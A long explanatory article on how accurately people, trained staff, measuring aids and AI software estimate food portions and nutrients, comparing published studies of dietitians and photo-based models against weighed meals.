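Someone who correctly judges the length, width and height of a block of cheese can calculate its volume. The volume of a heap of pasta also depends on the shape of its sides. A heap 12 cm across and 4 cm high holds about 150 ml if its sides are straight, like a cone's, and about 300 ml if they bulge like a dome's. Real heaps usually fall somewhere between, so someone who gets the width and height exactly right can still be far off.

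The air between pieces of food also affects how much a portion weighs. A heap that is a third air weighs 11% less than a heap of the same food and size that is a quarter air. A heap of lettuce can be mostly air. In the trial reported in *The international food unit*, people using a measuring cup overestimated the volume of lettuce by a median of 295%, while people guessing its weight without an aid underestimated it by 56%. Both groups may have made a similar mistake about how loosely the leaves were packed, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

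Rotating images of food on a screen doesn't make vegetables much easier to estimate. After nine months, only 11% of the Taiwanese students' vegetable estimates were within 10% of the correct amount, compared with 9% at the start. Ho and colleagues point out that leaves hide one another from every angle and that vegetables shrink by different amounts when cooked. Students usually learn how much they shrink by cooking them.

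A bowl gives a shapeless food a known shape, which Fatehah and colleagues offer as one reason more of the Malaysian professionals were accurate for the meal in a bowl than for the one on a plate. Practice can also work well for shapeless foods, as the Arizona training showed. People start out worse at estimating these foods, so they have more room to improve.

### Whether the gain lasts and carries over

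Most trials test retention after days or weeks. A week after training, the undergraduates who did matching drills had kept their gain, and the Basque students still estimated better than they had at the start. The Taiwanese courses lasted nine months, with no test after teaching ended.

Six months later, Weber retested 14 women who had taken the training, 14 who had not, and 25 who had taken it and then filled in four days of food diaries. Both trained groups kept their gain on all measures but one. With so few people, though, a statistical test can easily miss a real decline, so the results are good evidence that the training didn't wear off completely but weaker evidence that nothing was lost.

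The women with food diaries also got better at judging solid foods by their dimensions, but the visitors in Konstanz who had kept food records showed almost no advantage. Training before the diary could explain the difference, because a person who has just learned to measure food has a better standard for checking her estimates. Nobody tested this in either study.

The evidence is mixed on whether training carries over to untrained foods. In an early trial by Rapp and colleagues, feedback improved people's estimates, but the gain did not necessarily extend to foods left out of the training. Hausman and colleagues tested seven people on new foods, and five could estimate the target portion. Five of the seven studies in the 2023 review tested generalisation in some form. The Basque students were tested only on new amounts of the foods they had trained with.

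How well training carries over to new foods probably depends on the unit in which people learn to estimate. A person who can recognise a cupful of rice should do fairly well with a cupful of couscous, because the volume looks much the same, but would have to learn its weight separately. I would therefore expect training in cups to transfer better than training in grams, and training on many foods to transfer better than training on a few. I know of no trial that has made these comparisons.

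### Training hospital staff on trays

Hospital staff often need to know how much a patient has eaten. *Evaluation of an Innovative Method for Calculating Energy Intake of Hospitalized Patients* (Sullivan, Bopp and colleagues, 2016) describes training employees at a veterans' hospital in Arkansas to estimate this from the tray.

1. The trainees compare a tray from the hospital kitchen with a printed list of what it should hold, and correct the list where the two differ. After about ten minutes they leave the room.
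2. The trainer weighs every item on the tray.
3. The trainer throws away random amounts of the food, including drinks and condiments, to imitate a patient's meal. She weighs what remains and calculates the percentage of each item "eaten".
4. The trainees come back and independently write down what percentage of each item has gone.
5. Everyone enters their percentages into a computer program, which converts them to calories. The trainer enters the weighed percentages.
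6. Each trainee compares her total with those of the other trainees and with the total from the scale.

At breakfast, lunch and dinner each day, the trainees estimated portions and compared their estimates with the weighed values, until they were generally within 15%. They also held group sessions in which they repeatedly removed some food, reweighed the rest and looked at the result. These sessions helped most with foods such as stew. Photographs of the tray before and after the meal mainly helped catch slips, such as typing 100 instead of 10.

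To test the training, three employees judged 30 trays whose weights they didn't know. Their calorie totals averaged 0.3 kcal above the totals from weighing, with limits of agreement from about −80 to +80 kcal. Their estimates rose in step with the true values (slope 0.99), with no sign of compression. On the wards, six employees agreed closely with one another about real patients' meals (intraclass correlation 0.975), but nobody weighed that food to check their estimates.

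Nobody tested the employees before the training, so it's unclear how much of this accuracy came from it. Their task is also easier than the dietitian's because they only have to judge a proportion, which the students who looked at dots also did much better than naming a number. If the kitchen serves 200 g of stew and half is left, the patient ate 100 g, and the employee doesn't need to know what 100 g of stew looks like. Staff can also add food from outside the hospital to the list, but to turn a percentage of a visitor's home-cooked stew into calories, somebody has to know or estimate how much there was to begin with.

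### Training or a measuring aid

Giving people something to measure against takes less time than training them. *The international food unit* tested a 4 cm (64 ml) cube that divides into eight smaller cubes. The researchers randomly assigned 128 Australian adults, none with a nutrition degree, to use the cube, a lump of modelling clay of the same volume, a 250 ml measuring cup, or nothing. Those with an aid estimated volumes relative to it, and those without one estimated weights. Nearly all of the 17 foods were replicas. The table gives median signed errors, so a plus sign means people guessed too high.

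| Food | Cube | Clay | Measuring cup | No aid (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 foods | +19% | +45% | +88% | +24% |
| Rice | −12% | +6% | +38% | +26% |
| Pasta | +55% | +107% | +132% | +5% |
| Lettuce | +169% | +169% | +295% | −56% |
| Apple | −37% | −24% | +12% | +2% |

The cube did much better than the cup, but its advantage over having no aid was not statistically significant. It did make people more consistent, with the middle half of the overall errors spanning 50 percentage points, compared with 80 without an aid. For pasta, people without an aid were only 5% too high at the median, but the middle half of their errors spanned 100 points, so a typical guess was off by much more than 5%.

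The groups also had different tasks. Even a correct volume estimate still has to be converted into grams, which adds errors in density to the errors in the table, while an estimate made directly in grams already includes any errors in density.

A week after their course, the trained Basque students had a median signed error of 24%, about the same as the untrained Australians with no aid and slightly worse than those with the cube. The foods and the calculations differed too much for a fair comparison, but these results give no reason to think that three hours of training improves estimates more than a cube does. A proper test would give some people the training, some the cube, some both and some neither, and have all of them judge the same foods.

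Matalenas notes that an aid can improve a person's performance while she uses it but leave her no better once it is gone. That may be enough for a dietitian at a bedside, who can carry a cube, but a dietitian taking down a patient's description of last night's dinner has no food to compare the cube with. The researchers who designed the cube say that future studies should test whether training with it improves people's estimates when they no longer have it.

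People also need to be taught how to use visual aids. The checkered card in the photographs did not help most of the Malaysian professionals, and Fatehah and colleagues think they may not have been familiar with it. A few photographs of weighed portions beside the same card would show them how much food corresponds to a given number of squares.

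## How software estimates food from a photograph

A measuring cube on the table gives a person something to compare the food with. Software that works from a photograph needs such an object even more, because a photograph alone does not show how large anything is.

### Why one photograph does not fix size

A camera records the direction that light came from but not how far it travelled. A 20 cm plate photographed from 40 cm away fills the same part of the picture as a 30 cm plate photographed from 60 cm away. If the food on the second plate is also one and a half times as wide, deep and tall, the two photographs look identical, yet the second meal has 3.4 times the volume, so a mound of rice that holds 200 ml on the first plate holds 675 ml on the second.

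A photograph alone doesn't show how large the food is, a problem engineers call scale ambiguity. Vinod and Zhu (2026), in *Food Portion Estimation: From Pixels to Calories*, give the example of a small pizza near the camera and a large one farther away, which can look the same size, and note that infinitely many volumes fit the same picture. A sharper camera doesn't help, because the missing information has to come from a measurement or from knowledge of how big the objects in the picture usually are.

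### Measuring the scale

The simplest way to show scale in a photograph is to put an object of known size beside the food. If an 8 cm card spans 400 pixels, each centimetre takes up 50 pixels, and a mound of rice 500 pixels wide is 10 cm wide. This works only for things as far from the camera as the card. With the camera 40 cm above the table, the top of a 4 cm slice of cake is only 36 cm away, so it looks 11% wider than it is and 23% larger in area. Software can correct for this if it knows the height of the cake, which a photograph from directly above doesn't show.

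A second photograph from another position can supply the height. When a phone moves sideways, near things shift more across the picture than far ones, and the shift gives their distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the two positions ÷ shift

Suppose a phone with a focal length of 3,000 pixels takes two pictures from positions 10 cm apart. A point on the table that shifts by 750 pixels between the pictures is 40 cm away, and the top of a mound that shifts by 833 pixels is 36 cm away, so the mound is 4 cm high. The software needs an accurate figure for how far the phone moved. If it uses 10 cm when the phone moved 11 cm, every length comes out 9% too short and the volume 25% too low. The method also works poorly for soup, because a smooth surface has few details to match between the pictures.

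Depth sensors measure distance directly. Some project a pattern of infrared light and calculate distance from how the food distorts it, while some phone sensors time how long light takes to return. According to Vinod and Zhu, the pattern sensors often fail on shiny or transparent surfaces and in outdoor light, and phone sensors tend to smooth over small pieces such as rice grains and nuts. The software then counts the air between the pieces as food, much as people do with lettuce.

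Neither a second view nor a depth sensor shows the underside of the food, so the software must still assume where the food stops and the plate or bowl begins.

### Rebuilding the food in three dimensions

Without a second view or a sensor, software can assume a shape. It might treat a drink as a cylinder, or take a scanned model of a banana and resize it until its outline matches the one in the photograph. This suits foods with a standard form, but a scanned slice of pizza won't match one with a bite out of it, and a curry has no standard shape.

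Newer programs build a three-dimensional model of the food in a photograph, including a plausible guess at the hidden side. The shape can be very good, but the size is arbitrary, and a blueberry can come out as large as a pumpkin. In *Size Matters*, Vinod, Coburn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct the size. The network compares the original photograph with 75 pictures of the model, taken from all around it, and predicts the ratio of the food's true volume to the model's volume. The software then multiplies each dimension by the cube root of that ratio. If the ratio is 8, every length doubles.

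They tested it on 102 food items against several other methods.

| Method | Average error (ml) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average volume of all foods | 152 | 846 |
| Guess the average volume for that type of food | 135 | 203 |
| Predict a depth map from the photograph | 200 | 278 |
| Match a 3-D template, with a checkerboard for scale | 123 | 104 |
| GPT-4o, photograph only | 85 | 154 |
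| GPT-4o, photograph and the food's name | 84 | 63 |
| 3-D model with learned scale | 59 | 36 |

The percentage errors are so high because some of the foods are tiny, and guessing 200 ml for a 10 ml item is an error of 1,900%. This probably also explains why naming the food greatly reduced GPT-4o's percentage error but hardly changed its error in millilitres, since a name mostly rules out absurd sizes for small items.

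The learned scale did much better than guessing the average for each type of food, so the network was using information about the individual item. But every type of food in the test had also appeared in training, and each picture contained a single food, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar dish or a full plate.

### Predicting weight directly

Another approach trains a network on photographs of weighed food to predict weight without geometric calculations. Liao and Li (2026), in *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs*, combined such a network with a commercial language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The language model names each food, draws a box around it and gives a likely range for its density. The network divides the photograph into 576 patches and estimates how much of each patch belongs to each food and how high the food is piled there.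 A patch that is 70% rice and 30% peas adds 70% of its height to the rice. Adding up the patches gives a volume for each food, and multiplying by density gives its weight.

On cafeteria dishes, the language model alone was off by an average of 28.1 g per food, and the combined system by 16.7 g. The combined system also reduced the error from 66.9 to 43.6 g on Central Asian dishes and from 41.0 to 27.4 g on casual phone photographs. These figures leave out foods that the language model missed or misnamed. It found 87% of the food by weight in the cafeteria dishes but only 64% in the Central Asian ones, where it labeled the fried-dough sweet chak-chak "puffed rice cereal". Liao and Li trained a separate network for each collection and have not shown that one network works on all three.

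The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the names, boxes and densities, the error on the cafeteria dishes rose from 16.7 to 34.4 g. When they set every pile to the same height, the error rose only to 17.9 g, so the height estimates evidently added little. Those estimates were not measurements, because the network had no depth data to learn from. Most of the accuracy came from knowing what the food was and how much of the plate it covered.

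A multimodal language model used alone has no separate measuring step. It estimates amounts from what it learned about typical plates and servings during training on huge numbers of pictures and texts, many of them about food. Liao and Li compared five models this way on 100 dishes with at least two foods each. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 24 g per food, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26 g, GPT-5.5 27 g, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 36 g each. Liao and Li's own system had an error of 16.5 g on the same dishes. The five models differed much less in how well they found the foods than in how well they estimated the weights.

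### How the errors combine

If a method overestimates every length by 5%, it overestimates the volume by about 16%, because 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.16. Overestimating every length by just over 6% makes the volume 20% too high.

Volume then gets multiplied by density and by composition, and each brings its own error. When the errors are independent, their squares add:

total error ≈ √(volume error² + density error² + composition error²)

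Errors of 20% in volume, 10% in density and 10% in composition combine to √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 24%. For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, that is about 15 g. Halving the volume error would reduce the total to 17%, while halving the density error would reduce it only to 23%, so engineers put most of their effort into volume.

An error in scale affects every food in the photograph in the same direction. If the software misjudges the size of the plate and makes every volume 16% too high, the total is 16% too high however many foods there are.

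A language model may estimate a food's nutrient composition from memory instead of looking it up in a table, which makes this step easy to overlook. In *NUTRIMLLM*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate 65 nutrients, and scored them by percentage error with a penalty for missing answers. The models averaged between 49% and 75% when given only the name of a food, and between 118% and 138% on one set of photographs. The two tests used different foods, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much error the image step adds. Most of the 65 nutrients are vitamins, minerals and individual fats, and the models did better on energy, protein, carbohydrate and total fat.

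### What the photograph leaves out

A photograph can't show oil that has soaked into food, sugar that has dissolved, or the filling inside a burrito. *OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of sweet and sour pork. GPT-5.1 recognised the dish and listed the pork, pineapple and peppers, but estimated about 30 g of carbohydrate from the batter and fruit. The dish contained over 80 g, much of it sugar in the clear glaze.

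Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested four photo apps on 102 meals from a research kitchen that weighed ingredients to a tenth of a gram. HealthDay's *How Accurate Are Photo-Based Calorie Apps* reports that the apps underestimated the meals by 250 to 345 kcal on average, and fat by about 30 g. A gram of fat has about 9 kcal, so the missing fat accounts for about 270 kcal, most of the shortfall. The apps estimated carbohydrate better, and two of them made no significant error, according to epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026). In a follow-up with more than 200 other meals, the apps seemed to do worse on ketogenic meals, which are low in carbohydrate and high in fat.

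A photograph taken from above doesn't show how deep a bowl is, so two bowls with the same rim and the same visible surface of stew can look identical even if one holds 300 ml and the other 500 ml. *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* (Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues, 2025) found that the worst errors were more common among dishes in bowls. The height of food piled on a plate is similarly hard to judge, and Liao and Li found that their system consistently underestimated the heaviest portions.

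A person who can't see how deep a bowl is will assume a usual depth, and software trained on many meals does something similar. This compresses its estimates, so they rise proportionally less than the true amounts. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on photographs of 802 meals from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia, where staff had weighed everything that 152 adults ate. Li measured compression with the exponent that psychologists use for people. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for single meals, compared with about 0.75 for the people who judged chocolate candies starting from the smallest cup.

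Li interprets this as a pull toward a typical meal, and the protein results support that. All eight models underestimated daily protein, by 3% to 29%, and did worst on the meals richest in protein. A bias toward typical meals makes estimates more accurate for ordinary dinners but less accurate for unusual ones, such as a bodybuilder's.

### Telling the model more

If missing information is the problem, supplying it should help. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-5 on 195 dishes. They first gave it only the photograph, then added four facts that are hard to see: the type and amount of fat, the type and amount of sweetener, the fat content of any dairy product, and the kind of meat. Next they gave it the photograph with a full list of ingredients and their amounts, and finally the list without the photograph. The table shows the average size of the errors, whether too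 high or too low.

| What ChatGPT-5 was working from | Energy (kcal) | Fat (g) | Carbohydrate (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 123 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Photograph and the four facts | 92 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Photograph and full ingredient list | 53 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Full ingredient list, no photograph | 67 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The four facts reduced the error in fat by about a third and the error in carbohydrate by only 8%. This fits the results for the photo apps, whose errors were also mainly in fat. A dietitian can improve an estimate in the same way by asking whether the vegetables were fried in butter.

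The third and fourth stages are a different task, because someone who has weighed every ingredient can look up the values in a food table without a photograph. The 53 kcal result is therefore weak evidence about estimating by eye. Overall, adding the photograph to the ingredient list improved the estimates, apparently because it showed whether an ingredient was raw or cooked. For the 74 dishes from one American collection, though, ChatGPT-5 did about as well without the photograph (43 kcal) as with it (46 kcal).

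About half the dishes came from the recipe site Allrecipes, with photographs by its users. A user's plate may not match the serving that the site's calorie figure describes, so some of the error on those dishes may come from the reference value. On the 25 dishes that nutritionists cooked and weighed, estimates from the photograph alone were off by an average of 75 kcal, though those photographs included a ruler.

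### Plates with several foods

Jiang and colleagues gave six models pictures of restaurant, homemade and packaged food and raw ingredients. Portion accuracy fell toward zero as the number of foods whose weight the model had to estimate rose from one to six. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of ingredients in a dish and the error in its calorie estimate, with correlations of 0.37 at most.

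The two results are compatible. In a calorie total, an overestimate of the rice can cancel an underestimate of the chicken, but a score for each food counts both errors. Salt or garlic raises the number of ingredients but adds little weight. It isn't clear how Jiang and colleagues scored accuracy. If a picture counts as right only when every food in it is right, the score would fall as foods were added, even if the model judged each food equally well. A model that gets 40% of single foods right would get all six foods in a picture right about 0.4% of the time.

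The effect was milder in Liao and Li's system, which had an average error of 14.2 g per food on plates with one food and 17.1 g on plates with several. More foods seem to make estimation harder, since they hide one another and the software has to find where each one ends, but accuracy probably falls less abruptly than the collapse toward zero suggests.

In the same benchmark, GPT-5.1's average error in estimating weight was 185% for raw fruit and vegetables and 50% for restaurant food. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to scale ambiguity, since a cherry tomato and an ordinary tomato look alike without something to compare them with. The average exaggerates the difference, because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100%, but estimating a 15 g cherry tomato at 120 g is an error of 700%. A few errors that large will raise the average sharply.

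### The same photograph, again

A language model's answers vary from run to run because the model builds each answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities. Some variation usually remains even at the setting that should remove chance.

Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, an April 2026 post on a diabetes technology website, summarises a preprint that tested how AI models estimate carbohydrates from meal photographs. The author sent each of 13 photographs to each of four models more than 500 times, 26,904 queries in all, at the models' lowest randomness setting. The instructions, adapted from an app that people use to automate insulin delivery, also required a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food.

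The usual measure of such variation is the **coefficient of variation**, the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average. If a model's answers for one photograph average 60 g with a standard deviation of 6 g, the coefficient is 10%. The table gives the median coefficient across the photographs.

| Model | Coefficient of variation | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
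|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 0.91 | −0.14 |

The worst case was a photograph of a paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate. That range would be dangerous if someone used an estimate to set an insulin dose. The two figures are the extremes of more than 500 estimates, so two typical estimates would differ by much less, but a user who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is typical or extreme.

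Claude's estimates of the carbohydrate in a cheese sandwich were consistent but wrong. The packet listed 40 g for the two slices of bread, and all 510 of Claude's answers were about 28 g, or 12 g too low, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3%. Both Gemini models also averaged about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g. A person who tested only for consistency would have judged Claude's answers the most trustworthy.

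Averaging several answers reduces the variation but doesn't correct an error that every answer shares. If single answers have a coefficient of variation of 10%, the average of five varies by about 4.5%, but five wrong answers of 28 g still average 28 g. Diabettech suggests asking three to five times and treating a wide spread as a warning. That is sensible as long as a narrow spread isn't taken as evidence that the answers are accurate.

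The confidence scores gave no useful warning of errors. The strongest correlation, −0.17, accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, much like the self-ratings of the visitors in Konstanz. Claude's average error was 17.3 g when its stated confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 g when it was lower, though with only 13 photographs, one or two awkward dishes may explain that reversal. The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than the evidence on consistency, because only five of the photographs had reference values from packets or weighed portions.

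### Two photographs of one meal

Diabettech's design holds the photograph fixed, but in practice the photograph varies too. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, separated the variation between photographs from the variation between repeated estimates of the same photograph. They collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same meal, with ten pairs differing in camera angle and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. They sent each photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

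Call the two photographs A and B, and let D be the difference between one answer for A and one answer for B. Then:

expected D² = (average for A − average for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

When a model estimates the same food from several photographs, its answers vary for two reasons. Variation between images shows how much the answer depends on how someone took the picture, and variation within an image shows how much the answer changes when the model is run again on the same picture. The two variances add because each request is independent of the others.

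Suppose the answers for photograph A average 60 g and those for photograph B average 72 g, each with a standard deviation of 5 g. If D is the difference between one answer for A and one for B, the expected D² is 144 + 25 + 25 = 194, which has a square root of about 14 g. Averaging many answers for each photograph would remove the 50 that comes from the variances, but the averages would still differ by 12 g. To reduce that part of the variation, a user has to take more photographs.

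GPT-5.1 was less consistent overall than the older GPT-4o. Its run-to-run variation was similar, but its answers depended more on which photograph it was given. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes moved than when the camera did, while GPT-5.1's changed about equally in both cases. Energy estimates varied least in relative terms. Estimates of salt and fibre, which are hard to see in a picture, varied much more, as one would expect if the models were guessing.

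The formula measures consistency, not accuracy, and Wang and colleagues did not compare any answer with a true value. A model that answered "50 g" to every photograph would have no variation of either kind.

### The models of late 2026

Li's October 2026 test included newer models from Google (Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash), Anthropic (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5) and OpenAI (the astra, luna and 6.1 sol versions of GPT-6). For 100 of the meals, Li asked each model three times. The median coefficient of variation for a meal was between 3.5% and 8.2%, depending on the model, and two answers about the same meal differed on average by 6% to 12% of the true energy. But the average error over all 100 meals changed by at most 1.4 percentage points from one round to the next. A study that reports only such averages will make a model look more consistent than it is for a single meal.

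Run-to-run variation is now a small part of the total error. If a model's typical error is 20% and its answers vary by 6% from run to run, removing that variation would only bring the error down to about 19%. Giving the models more time to reason noticeably improved only the smallest, Haiku 5.5.

Li also used photographs of each tray, taken by trial staff before and after the meal, to estimate how much people had eaten. When the models estimated each photograph separately and the second estimate was subtracted from the first, six of the eight models underestimated the energy eaten by 8% to 34%, because they estimated hundreds of calories on nearly empty trays. In an earlier study that Li cites, estimates for trays with at most 5% of their energy left were 39% to 83% of those for the full trays, depending on the model. If a model correctly estimates a full tray at 600 kcal but puts the nearly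 empty one at 240 kcal, subtraction gives 360 kcal for someone who ate nearly everything. Subtraction worked better for the dietitians who fitted wire meshes to food, because they overestimated the served food and the leftovers by similar amounts.

Putting both photographs in one request worked better, with average errors between 17% and 25%. The models' estimates of the share eaten were off by only 5 to 8 percentage points on average. Like the students with the dots and the hospital staff with the trays, the models judged proportions better than amounts. But Li found that much of the gain was possible without the second photograph. Most people in the trial ate nearly everything, so it was enough to multiply the estimate from the first photograph by 0.87, the average share eaten. Compared with this method, using the second photograph lowered the error by a further 2 to 4 points, mainly for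 people who left a lot.

Using only the first photograph, Sonnet 5.5 estimated the energy people ate with an average error of −1 kcal per meal. The error was this small because the model underestimated the food served by 104 kcal, nearly the same as the 103 kcal people left on their trays. For a group that finished its meals, the model's estimates would have been about 100 kcal too low.

For whole-day estimates from both photographs, only Gemini 3.8 Flash had limits of agreement (−28% to +27%) that narrowly fell within the ±30% Li had set in advance. The larger Gemini 4 Argon had limits of −25% to +34%. These were tidy photographs of trays from one kitchen, with a colour card in view, so errors on ordinary phone pictures could well be larger.

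Li also tried correcting each model with 20 weighed meals from other people, much as a dietitian weighs a few plates to calibrate her estimates. Opus 5.5's average error for a day fell from +12.1% to +0.5%, and most of the other models improved too. The limits of agreement narrowed for some models and widened for others, and for two models fewer days came within 191 kcal of the true value than before.

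## Dietitians and software judging the same meals

Published error figures for software and for dietitians usually come from different meals, and some meals are much harder to judge than others. Comparing the two directly requires having both judge the same meals and checking their estimates against the weighed food. A handful of studies have done at least part of this, most with ten dietitians or fewer.

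### A tie in Bern

Engineers at the University of Bern built GoCARB, a phone app that estimates the carbohydrate in a meal for people with type 1 diabetes. The user photographs the meal from two angles with a reference card beside the plate. The app calculates the volume of the food and converts it to carbohydrate using the US Department of Agriculture's database. *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation* (Vasiloglou, Mougiakakou and colleagues, 2018) compared the app with six dietitians from Switzerland, Austria and Germany. Each had at least five years' experience of counting carbohydrate with diabetes patients, and they averaged 12 years.

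The researchers bought 54 meals from a hospital restaurant in Bern in the summer of 2014, photographed them and weighed every item. Each plate held a protein food, a starchy food and a vegetable, with no overlap between them. In 2016 the dietitians estimated the carbohydrate in each meal from the same photographs the app had used. Their mean absolute error was 14.9 g, and the app's was 14.8 g. About 35% of the dietitians' estimates and 37% of the app's were within 10 g of the true amount.

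The errors varied so much from meal to meal that, with 54 meals, the difference between the dietitians and the app is known only to within about 4 g either way. The dietitians' estimates correlated more closely with the true values (0.89, against 0.76 for the app). Since the average errors were equal, more of the dietitians' error probably came from a bias or a wrong slope, which weighing a few plates could correct, and more of the app's from scatter.

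The dietitians also had smaller average errors than the app at each meal size. Their errors averaged 5.9 g on 16 small meals, 7.6 g on 16 medium meals and 19.4 g on 16 large meals, compared with 8.5, 11.3 and 20.7 g for the app. None of the three differences was statistically significant, but the averages over all 48 meals are 11.0 g for the dietitians and 13.5 g for the app, which is hard to reconcile with a tie. The six meals missing from the breakdown can't explain this, because the dietitians would have needed an average error of 46 g on them, which would have made their errors more spread out than the study reports. Perhaps the researchers averaged the six dietitians' answers before calculating the errors by size, which would make the dietitians look more accurate than they were individually.

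The scoring also helped the app because the app and the reference values used the same American database. Four of the dietitians used exchange lists, which put vegetables at 5 g of carbohydrate a cup, while the database gives 11.2 g for a cup of boiled broccoli. Even a dietitian who judged the volume of broccoli perfectly would have been about 6 g too low per cup. The app also recorded zero carbohydrate whenever it recognised meat or fish, and so scored perfectly on both. Dietitians tended to add some, probably because of the sauce around the meat and a thin crust on some of the fish. This counted as error, though they would have been right in a kitchen that thickens its sauces with flour.

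Vasiloglou and colleagues did not test soups, sauces or mixed dishes such as lasagne, and they warn that the app may do worse on these foods. Two of the researchers work in the group that developed the app.

### ChatGPT and seven dietitians

General language models don't need a list of permitted foods. O'Hara and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 on photographs of 38 meals typical of what Irish adults eat, each in a small, a medium and a large portion. The model named 463 of the 547 foods in the 114 photographs and only 35 that were not there, but its weight estimates were much less reliable.

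| Portion | True average weight (g) | ChatGPT's average estimate (g) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 408 | 430 | +5% |
| Medium | 581 | 426 | −27% |
| Large | 798 | 530 | −34% |

The true weight nearly doubled from the small meals to the large ones, but ChatGPT's estimates rose by only 23%. A power function through those two points has an exponent of about 0.31. This compression is far stronger than people showed with the candies or Li found in the models of late 2026. The average estimate for the medium meals was slightly lower than for the small ones.

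O'Hara and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had learned the recommended portions in dietary guidelines, which tend to be smaller than what people eat. Guidelines in various countries put a portion of potatoes at 50 to 250 g, for instance, while the photographs showed 180 to 360 g. The photographs gave few clues to scale, since only cutlery lay beside the food. The researchers also put all the meals of one size into a single chat, which may have added to the problem because ChatGPT never had a small and a large version of the same dish to compare.

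Comparing only averages would have hidden most of the error in individual estimates. The median meal contained 524.5 kcal and ChatGPT's median estimate was 525, a difference of 0.1%, but its calorie estimates for individual meals were off by about 27% on average.

The seven dietitians judged only the 38 medium portions, and only for energy, protein and carbohydrate. With ChatGPT counted as an eighth rater, the intraclass correlation was 0.67 for protein, 0.56 for energy and a poor 0.31 for carbohydrate. Leaving ChatGPT out made no significant difference. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performed comparably to the dietitians.

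That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers had weighed the food but left the true values out of this calculation, so ChatGPT may have been more accurate than most of the dietitians or may have shared their errors.

The Bern dietitians agreed with one another much more closely than those in O'Hara's study, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86. They counted carbohydrate regularly, had a reference card in the picture and could use exchange lists. O'Hara and colleagues asked their dietitians to estimate quickly without consulting any source, and three of the seven never estimated carbohydrate at work. The Bern plates also came in three sizes, which raises an intraclass correlation, while O'Hara's dietitians saw only one size.

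### Ten dietitians and ten tools in Hiroshima

*Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) compared dietitians' and AI tools' estimates with weighed food. It covers 15 Japanese hospital meals, all photographed from 50 cm directly above. Ten dietitians with more than five years' clinical experience and ten AI tools estimated energy, protein, fat and carbohydrate from the photographs. The tools included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several diet apps.

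The correlation between the tools' energy estimates and the true values ranged from 0.21 to 0.89. The researchers picked three tools for detailed analysis: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an app called Foodita. These three underestimated energy by 1.0% to 2.9% on average, close to the dietitians' 0.8%. They overestimated fat by 24% to 30%, while the dietitians' bias stayed under 5%. None of the three came within 10% of the true fat content on more than two of the 15 meals.

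The energy result is weaker than it looks because the hospital had planned every meal to provide about 600 kcal, so guessing 600 for every photograph would have given a small average error. The best tools must have picked up some of the differences between meals, because their estimates correlated with the true values, but such a narrow range is an easy test of compression (overestimating small meals and underestimating large ones).

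The researchers also chose the three tools by their results on these same 15 meals. A tool qualified if its correlation for energy was above 0.80, its mean absolute error was under 50 kcal and more than half of its estimates were within 10%. With so few meals, a tool can qualify by luck. Foodita was within 10% on eight meals, and one fewer would have excluded it. The three tools would probably do somewhat worse on new meals. The study's general conclusion that AI is precise enough for hospital use also doesn't account for the seven tools that failed.

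All three language models date from 2024, so they were old by the time the study appeared in March 2026. Newer ones might do better on fat, though the oil in a dish is no easier to see.

The dietitians did have an advantage on fat, but it may have had little to do with judging by eye. The study's explanation is that experienced dietitians know how hospitals cook, while the models may assume standard recipes with more fat. Someone who knows that the kitchen uses little oil can estimate the fat correctly without seeing it. The study's acknowledgements list dietitians at Itsukaichi Memorial Hospital who made estimates, and nutrition staff there who helped prepare and weigh the meals. Knowing how a hospital cooks is useful on the ward but would be misleading in a restaurant.

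A figure such as −0.8% also pools ten people's answers, so high and low estimates may have cancelled out, as they did for rice in the Malaysian study.

### Leftovers, seen in a photograph and on the tray

In the studies so far, both dietitians and software worked from photographs. *A Food Intake Estimation System Using an Artificial Intelligence–Based Model* (Tagi, Hamada and colleagues, 2024) also included nurses who saw the real food. The study used 100 trays left by patients on a liquid diet at Tokushima University Hospital in Japan. Each tray had three dishes to judge: rice gruel, vegetable soup, and a fruit juice or fermented milk. As nine nurses collected the trays, they recorded how much of each dish the patient had eaten, in steps of 10%. Researchers then photographed and weighed the leftovers. Six dietitians and an AI model judged the photographs on the same scale.

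The table converts the answers into the energy each patient took in.

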